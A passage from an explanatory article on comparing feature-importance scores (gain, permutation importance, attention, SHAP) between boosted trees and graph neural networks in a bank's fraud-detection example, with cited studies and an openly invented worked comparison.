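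It is more useful to compare two scores for the same network, because a difference between models then can't explain the result. Dubbeldam and colleagues report that the FT-Transformer paper ranked features by attention and by integrated gradients, and found a high rank correlation between the two on several real datasets. The two scores could still share an error.

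## How to compare a graph network with a tree ensemble

One of the bank's charts shows gain scores for the boosted trees, and the other shows attention weights for the graph network. Either the difference in models or the difference in scores could explain why account age ranks first in one chart and doesn't appear in the other.

The analysts can't solve this by computing each built-in score for the other model, because trees have no attention weights and graph networks have no splits. Permutation importance needs only predictions, so it works for both:

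| Score | Boosted trees | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or MDI | Ranks columns | – |
| Attention weight | – | Ranks transfers |
| Permutation importance | Ranks columns | Ranks columns |

Comparing gain with permutation importance for the same trees shows the effect of changing the score, and comparing permutation importance between the trees and the graph network shows the effect of changing the model. *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026) makes the second comparison in chemistry, applying permutation importance to a graph network and to LightGBM with the same molecular substructures as features. Attention weights rank transfers, so the analysts should compare them with another transfer score for the same network, such as the effect of deleting each transfer.

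### Give both models the same information

The bank's trees used no data about an account's counterparties, and that difference alone can change how features rank. Navarro and colleagues prove that in a graph convolutional network, the graph can make a feature important or unimportant regardless of how useful it is without the graph. For example, a feature may separate mules from honest accounts well on its own. If mules deal mostly with honest accounts, averaging over neighbours blurs the difference, and the feature may even add to the network's error.

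Tang and colleagues give the trees access to the graph by adding columns:

1. Start with each account's own columns.
2. Summarise each column over the account's neighbours, for example by its average, and add the results to the table.
3. Summarise the new columns over the neighbours again, which brings in accounts two transfers away.
4. Train the trees on the wider table.

They found that two rounds were usually enough. With averages, two rounds would turn 58 columns into 174. The effect on accuracy varied widely between datasets, as these areas under the precision-recall curve (out of 100) show:

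| Dataset | XGBoost, own columns only | XGBoost with neighbour summaries | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Social (social media accounts) | 16.6 | 97.3 | 32.1 |
| Tolokers (crowd workers) | 40.1 | 53.9 | 45.3 |
| T-Finance (financial accounts) | 82.6 | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Elliptic (payments) | 76.9 | 77.8 | 27.5 |

On T-Social, a comparison between plain XGBoost and the GAT would mostly reflect the missing columns. On Elliptic, the GAT predicts so poorly that its importance scores would be weak evidence about the data.

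*Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) reports a smaller benefit. Adding features from up to two steps away improved the precision-recall score of boosted trees by 0.02, and the resulting model beat three graph networks by 0.04 to 0.13. According to SHAP values, the trees used features of a neighbouring administrator and company, but the company's own legal form contributed most.

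Simple summaries usually capture most of what a graph network can learn from the neighbours. In *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026) gave an ordinary neural network the mean, sum, maximum, minimum or standard deviation of the neighbours' features. That network matched or beat graph networks on 12 of 14 benchmarks, all except Minesweeper and Roman Empire, where the best graph networks have 10 to 15 layers. If the bank's trees still predict much worse than the graph network after careful tuning, the table probably lacks something the graph network uses.

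The added columns also show how far away the useful information is. In Minesweeper, each node is a square on the board and the model predicts which squares hide bombs. The highest SHAP score went to the share of neighbouring squares with no bombs next to them. This makes sense because a single such neighbour proves that a square is safe.

Graph networks and tree ensembles can use the same information differently. Tang and colleagues plotted the boundaries that several models drew between normal and anomalous nodes. The graph networks drew smooth boundaries, while the tree ensembles could mark off several separate clusters of anomalies. A comparison of importance scores should detect these differences once the models have the same inputs.

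### Use the same accounts, loss and shuffle

A comparison should use the same test accounts for both models and the same loss, such as the fall in the area under the precision-recall curve. Both models should also have the same access to test accounts during training. When Tang and colleagues hid the test nodes and their edges during training on Elliptic, the score of a graph convolutional network fell from 73.9 to 15.0, while that of XGBoost with neighbour summaries fell only from 89.6 to 76.2.

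The shuffle must also be the same for both models. To test account age, the analysts should shuffle the ages over all accounts, recalculate the neighbour averages from the shuffled ages, and run both models on the result. Moving the trees' two columns, age and average neighbour age, to new rows together would be easier, but it would be a different test.

The earlier homophily example, in which five connected accounts always share one value, shows how much this matters. Shuffling the two table columns together would give the trees a matching pair from another row, and the feature would score 2. Shuffling the values over the nodes gives a score of 1.3125 for the graph network. The trees would appear to rely on the feature about 50% more than the graph network does, even if both models computed the same function.

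Correlated columns, such as the number of senders and the number of incoming transfers, should be in one group for both models. Otherwise the two models may divide the credit between the columns differently.

Transfers need a separate ranking. *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) scores the network separately from the node features, and notes that there is no obvious way to permute a network. The bank's analysts could rewire a random set of edges or all the edges of some nodes, but nobody knows how much this choice affects the score. Either way, they can rewire the graph once, recalculate the neighbour averages and give both models the same altered graph. To score a single transfer, they can delete it for both models.

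### How much the scores vary

A difference between two models means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of one model. Scores can change for four reasons:

| What changes | What stays the same | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Model and test accounts | Repeat the shuffle |
| Training seed | Training and test accounts | Retrain with other seeds |
| Data sample | Training method | Draw new training and test accounts, then retrain |
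| Choice of model | Accuracy, approximately | Score other models that predict about as well |

Error bars from repeated shuffles cover only the first of these.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, found large variation even among perfect classifiers. They trained three types of graph network, including GATs, to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. In the first (Erdős–Rényi), edges join random pairs of nodes. In the second (Barabási–Albert), each new node is more likely to attach to nodes that already have many neighbours, so a few hubs form. Each node had four features: its degree (number of neighbours), its neighbours' average degree, how often its neighbours are connected to each other, and its core number, which measures how densely connected its part of the graph is.

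Although every network reached 100% accuracy, GNNExplainer's feature scores changed with the type of network, the number of layers, the size of the representations and the random seed. The two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distribution, yet degree often ranked no higher than the neighbours' average degree or the core number.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge two possible causes of the change with the seed. The retrained network may rely on different features, or GNNExplainer's search may have reached a different solution. Running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one saved network would isolate the second cause. The search probably contributes, because Di Mauro and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly related edge rankings.

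The low rank of degree is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph adds three edges, almost every node has a core number of 3. An Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of edges has nodes with different core numbers. A network could therefore classify the graphs from the core number alone, and an explanation of that network that ranked the core number first would be faithful.

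### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Fisher and colleagues developed a measure called model class reliance for the last row of the table above. It is the range of a feature's permutation importance over all the good models of a chosen class:

range = from the lowest to the highest PI(f), over all models f with loss(f) ≤ loss(reference model) + ε

Here ε is the extra loss the analyst will tolerate. Fisher and colleagues use the term "Rashomon set" for the models within this tolerance, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

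Suppose the outcome is x + noise, where x and the noise each have variance 1, and the table contains x twice, as x₁ and x₂. Every model of the form w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, with w between 0 and 1, has a loss of 1 on the unshuffled rows. Shuffling x₁ raises the loss to 1 + 2w², so the ratio of the two losses ranges from 1, when the model ignores x₁, to 3, when it uses only x₁. Shuffling both columns in the same order gives a ratio of 3 for every model. The data therefore determine how important the pair is to a good model, but not how important x₁ is.

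If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and the bank can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it. The class can include several types of model, so the bank could put its trees and its graph network in the same class.

Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Since they couldn't examine COMPAS itself, they looked at models that predicted its scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. They assumed that at least one of these models relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

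Nobody has a general way to compute the exact range for neural networks. Instead, the bank could train many graph networks with different seeds and settings, keep those within, say, one point of the best, and report the lowest and highest importance scores. The true range could be wider, because training may miss some good models.

### Average the predictions or the scores

The analysts can average the importance scores of the ten trained networks, or average the networks' predictions and score the combined model. The results usually differ. In the example with two copies, suppose half the networks use only x₁ and half use only x₂. Shuffling x₁ raises the loss by 2 for the first half and by 0 for the second, so the average score for x₁ is 1. The combined model is ½x₁ + ½x₂, and its score for x₁ is only 0.5.

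*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* compares the two approaches as ways of estimating how important a feature is to the best possible predictor. For refitting importance, combining the models first is more accurate, because the combined model is closer to that predictor. Averaging the scores leaves each model's own error in place. Under squared error, apart from the sampling error of the test data,

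error of the combined model's score = error of the averaged scores × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B]

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 55% of its former size.

One test used blood proteins to predict the body mass index of 46,382 people. Ten LightGBM models had an average R² of 0.54, and a model combining them had an R² of 0.62. Two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat also had clearer refitting scores in the combined model. When the ten models' scores were averaged instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

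Combining models produced a barely visible improvement in permutation importance. The same model makes the predictions before and after the shuffle, so much of its error cancels when we subtract one loss from the other. The bank therefore has little reason to combine models for its main comparison, though it should do so if it also reports refitting importance. If it uses a single network to flag accounts, it also needs that network's own scores, since the combined model may rely on different features. The experiments covered trees and several kinds of model for tabular data, but no graph networks.

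### Checks with known answers

Real data have no correct ranking, so the analysts should test the whole procedure on changes whose effect they know in advance:

| Change | Expected permutation importance on test accounts |
|---|---|
| Add a column of random numbers | About zero |
| Add a copy of a real column | Usually lower for each column, about the same for the pair |
| Shuffle the training labels and retrain | About zero for every column |
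| Plant an artificial signal | High for the planted column |

*Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) divides every score by that of a random column, so a feature with a value of about 1 is no more predictive than noise. This ratio can be unstable on held-out rows, where the random column's expected score is zero. If a feature scores 1 in two runs but the random column scores 0.02 and then 0.05, the feature's ratio falls from 50 to 20. Showing the random column as a separate bar in the chart is safer. In a graph network, a clearly positive score for that column can mean that the network has used the random numbers to memorise individual accounts.

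The test with shuffled labels also shows why built-in scores are poor evidence. Trees trained on the meaningless labels will still credit some column for each split, and attention weights will still add up to one, so both charts will look as informative as before. If permutation importance on the real test labels stays well above zero, the true labels may be leaking in through another column, such as the share of counterparties already flagged.

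The analysts can plant a signal to test whether the procedure detects reliance on neighbours. In a copy of the data, they could mark a random 5% of accounts in a new yes/no column, then label an account as fraud if it received money from a marked account. They should then confirm that both models have learned to find the relabelled accounts. If so, the marker should score high when the analysts shuffle it at the neighbours and about zero when they shuffle it only at the account itself.

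### A worked comparison

All the scores in this example are invented. The bank adds neighbour averages to the trees' table, trains each model with ten seeds, and shuffles each group of columns on the same test accounts. Permutation importance is the fall in the area under the precision-recall curve, in points out of 100, averaged over the ten seeds:

| Feature group | Trees, share of total gain | Trees, permutation | Graph network, permutation |
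|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 31% | 6.1 | 12.4 |
| Senders and transfers | 24% | 11.8 | 10.9 |
| Pass-through share | 19% | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Share of transfers at night | 14% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Identity check | 8% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Random column | 4% | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The graph network relies on account age more than on any other group, although age never appeared in the attention chart. Leaving out the random column, five groups form ten pairs, which give these values of Kendall's tau:

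| Comparison | Pairs in opposite orders | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Trees: gain and permutation | Age and senders; age and pass-through; night and identity | (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 |
| Permutation: trees and graph network | Age and senders; age and pass-through | (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 |
| Trees' gain and graph network's permutation | Night and identity | (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 |

The last comparison differs in both score and model, yet it shows the closest agreement. Gain overstates how much the trees rely on age, perhaps because age in days offers so many possible splits, and the graph network does rely heavily on age. The two differences cancel, so an analyst who saw only the 0.8 would miss the disagreement between the models.

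Before looking for a cause, the analysts check the variation between seeds. In the graph network, age scores between 10.8 and 13.9, and senders and transfers between 9.5 and 12.6. These ranges overlap, so the order of those two groups is uncertain. The order of age and pass-through share is the same for every seed within each model, and opposite between the models, so the analysts investigate that pair. They shuffle age separately at the account being scored and at its neighbours:

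| Where they shuffle age | Trees | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| At the account only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| At its neighbours only | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| At both | 6.1 | 12.4 |

The models rely about equally on an account's own age, so the disagreement comes from the neighbours. One possible reason is that an average can hide a single new counterparty. If an account has 39 counterparties aged 1,000 days and one aged 10 days, their average age is still 975 days. The graph network could give the new account a large attention weight, but the trees receive only the average.

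To test this explanation, the analysts add the age of the youngest neighbour to the trees' input table and retrain the trees. The trees' score for age rises from 6.1 to 10.6, above the pass-through share at 7.9 and close to senders and transfers at 11.1. Most of the disagreement therefore came from a missing column. The two models still rank one pair of features in opposite orders, but runs of the graph network with different seeds don't establish a clear order for that pair. If the trees' score for age had stayed near 6, the analysts would have replaced the ages of whole neighbourhoods at once, to check whether the graph network was reacting to unrealistic mixtures of old and new accounts.

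## Reporting importance scores to practitioners

The bank's analysts now know why the two models ranked account age differently, but the investigators will see only a chart and a few sentences. Studies of data scientists suggest that a chart alone will mislead many readers, including trained ones.

### How data scientists read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people at a large technology company explore the census income data with a model and an explanation tool. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and five used SHAP with boosted trees. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed a problem, and only three noticed that two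 education columns held the same information.

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues the researchers tested, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38, couldn't explain it, and accepted it because the chart showed it so clearly.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people, 97 of whom saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared at the top. This group had less confidence in the model but was not significantly more likely to voice suspicions, and rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Only 1.9% of participants explained the score axis of the overall importance chart accurately, and another 1.9% did so partly. About 48% repeated the axis title, and another 48% misunderstood it. Some of those who repeated the title may have understood more than they wrote,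 but the bank still shouldn't label an axis "importance". "Points of accuracy lost when we shuffle this column" would be harder to misread, as long as the caption names the accuracy measure.

### When two explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most called it a disagreement if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Twenty-four thought that the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared.

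The direction of a feature's effect mattered to 19 of the 25, but MDI, permutation importance and attention weights don't indicate it. An investigator who reads that account age is important may assume that new accounts are riskier, which the score doesn't show. The bank should report the direction separately.

Krishna and colleagues propose several measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also put in the same position. In the bank's comparison, permutation importance ranked the same three groups highest for the trees and the graph network, but each group's position differed, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. These measures need a baseline when the table has few features. One of the study's tests compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least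 three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. If a linear model has a coefficient of 3 on a feature whose value is 0, the gradient is 3 but gradient times input is 0, and both are correct. In the study's tests on tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, which is consistent with each pair measuring something different.

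The study also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to compare pairs of explanations of a neural network's predictions. In 68% of responses, they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often explanations disagree in everyday work. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, a version of Shapley values that works with any model, 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. Their reasons were often the method's theory or publication date (33%) or a match with their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition favors the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most faithful to the model.

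According to the paper, 12 of the 14 people who responded about their everyday work (86%) relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or offered no way to resolve disagreements. Seven had personal rules and five had no method. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness or something similar.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Practitioners would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other debugging and validation, and it would be sensible to treat the bank's charts the same way. Neither Kaur's nor Krishna's study tested charts of MDI, permutation importance or attention weights, so investigators may misread those charts in other ways.

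### Three published examples

In *Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network*, Fanshawe, Masih and Cameron (2025) predict how closely pairs of S&P 500 stocks will move together over the next ten days. They average the attention weights across heads and add them up by sector. They interpret the results as relative influence, but caution that attention doesn't imply causality.

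The caution is correct but too weak, because the attention weights may not even show which companies influenced the forecast. Each forecast is a recent historical correlation plus a correction from the network, and the weights affect only the correction. The correction also uses each stock's own data and a separate record for each pair of stocks, and both can affect the output without passing through the weights.

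A sector's total attention also depends on how many companies it contains. Finance, health care and information technology each received between 13% and 18% of energy stocks' attention, while the energy sector itself usually received 4% to 9%. If 25 of 500 companies were in energy and 65 in finance, equal attention to every company would give energy 5% and finance 13%. Fanshawe and colleagues acknowledge that part of the pattern is mechanical but still treat it as a real relationship.

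Changes in attention over time are more informative. During the COVID-19 crash, energy stocks' attention to their own sector rose from 5% to 35%, which is hard to explain by sector size. A reader may conclude that the network's attention shifted towards energy companies. The researchers would need to remove those connections and run the network again to find out whether the forecasts depended on that shift.

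The paper's conclusion also cites "attention diagnostics" as the source of its finding that market volatility, oil prices and interest rates matter most. That ranking actually came from gradient times input, so a reader who distrusts attention would discount it for the wrong reason.

Sun and colleagues make it easier to check their claims by reporting four scores for the same random forests. The forests predict the size of a simulated galaxy from four properties of the dark-matter halo around it:

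| Score, as a share of the total | Concentration | Spin | Inner density slope | Share of ordinary matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | 0.303 | 0.241 | 0.267 | 0.188 |
| Permutation, held-out rows | 0.389 | 0.231 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| Permutation, out-of-bag rows | 0.395 | 0.235 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| SHAP | 0.372 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.128 |

Concentration ranks first in every row, but the second-ranked feature depends on the score. The paper's appendix therefore puts spin and slope in the same tier, whereas its conclusion ranks spin second. Averaging the four rows gives spin a small lead over slope, 0.238 to 0.229, but this counts permutation importance twice. If the two permutation rows count as one, spin and slope tie at 0.240.

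The conclusion also ranks concentration first "across all diagnostics", but concentration ranks third in a separate regression in the paper when interactions are left out, with 0.463 against 0.477 for spin and 0.492 for slope. These differences are small, so a fair summary is that concentration usually ranks first and the order of spin and slope is unclear.

A causal reading is safer here than in the bank's data, because the researchers set the four properties and simulated nearly every combination. That reading applies only to the simulations, which leave out mergers between galaxies, and to the range of values the researchers chose.

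*Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* predicts the published accuracy of satellite-image classifiers from 14 features of the studies that tested them. Shuffling the share of the largest class, the only feature with a clear effect, multiplied the prediction error by 1.47 on average. The paper plots the spread of these error ratios as well as their average.

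Even that spread is probably too narrow. The 86 rows come from only 20 studies, one of which supplies 27 rows, and the paper assigns rows to folds at random, so rows from one study can end up in both the training and the test data. Keeping each study in a single fold would better test how the model does on new studies, just as the bank should keep all the accounts of a fraud ring together. A reader may conclude that the fitted model relies on class balance, but cannot conclude that image resolution or classifier type makes no difference.

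### Which score answers which question

The bank's staff will use the scores for different decisions, and no single ranking suits them all:

| Question | Best available evidence | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on something it shouldn't? | Permutation importance on new accounts, plus Shapley values with independent sampling | Whether an acceptable column stands in for a forbidden one |
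| Which data should the bank keep buying? | Refitting importance for each data source as a whole | The value of data the bank has never had |
| Why did the model flag this account? | The change in its score when the analysts alter a column or delete a transfer | Whether the account is really a mule |
| What would reduce fraud? | None of the importance scores | The effect of any new policy |

For debugging, a gap between the two scores can indicate overfitting, and a suspiciously high permutation score can indicate a column that leaks the target.

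Importance scores from the existing models can't show how useful a data source would be if the bank hasn't bought it. The analysts could buy the data for a sample of accounts, train models with and without it, and compare their accuracy.

Changing a flagged account's inputs and rescoring it shows what would have lowered its score better than Shapley values do, as long as the changed account is realistic. But the result describes only the model's behavior, and only a trial of a new policy would show whether the policy reduces fraud.

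The table omits MDI and attention weights because neither is the best evidence for any of these questions. Both are still useful for finding columns or transfers to test.

### What each score supports

The bank's figures give one supported sentence and one common overstatement for each score. Total gain stands in for MDI because the trees are boosted:

| Score | Supported | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
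| MDI or total gain | "Splits on account age produced 31% of the trees' total reduction in training loss." | "Account age explains 31% of fraud." |
| Permutation importance | "Shuffling account age lowered the graph network's precision-recall area by 12.4 points on the test accounts." | "Without account age, the bank would lose 12.4 points." |
| Attention weight | "In this head, account A gave its first counterparty 70% of its attention." | "This counterparty accounts for 70% of A's fraud score." |

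The gain figure describes the model's training rather than fraud itself. The claim about permutation importance is overstated because it treats shuffling a feature as equivalent to retraining the model without it. The attention example is the least accurate, because A's first counterparty contributed less than a fifth of the fraud score.

### A note for the investigators

The bank's analysts could send the investigators the following note about the graph network. Its figures are fictional and extend the earlier comparison.

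> The graph network relies most on account age and on the number of senders and transfers, but it isn't clear which of these two groups matters more. The analysts tested the network on 20,000 accounts from a later period than its training data, including 520 known mules. They shuffled one group of columns at a time, without retraining, and measured the fall in the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the network ranks mules above other accounts (a perfect score is 100). Across ten networks trained with different random seeds, the average fall was 12.4 points for account age (range 10.8 to 13.9), 10.9 for senders and transfers (9.5 to 12.6), 7.6 for pass-through share (6.7 to 8.8), 2.9 for identity check (2.1 to 3.6), 1.2 for share of transfers at night (0.6 to 1.9), and 0.1 for random numbers included for comparison (−0.2 to 0.3). The ranges don't include the uncertainty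 from testing on a different set of accounts, and the falls overlap, so they don't add up to the network's total accuracy. Senders and transfers usually rise and fall together, so the analysts shuffled them as one group, and the score doesn't show which of the two the network uses more. Account age includes the ages of an account's counterparties, which matter at least as much to the network as the account's own age. Shuffling can create unusual mixtures of old and new accounts, which may make the score for age too high or too low. The scores don't show whether a high or a low value raises suspicion, what causes fraud, or why the network flagged a particular customer. For questions about a particular customer, the account can be sent to the analysts, who can change its details or remove individual transfers and see how its fraud score responds.
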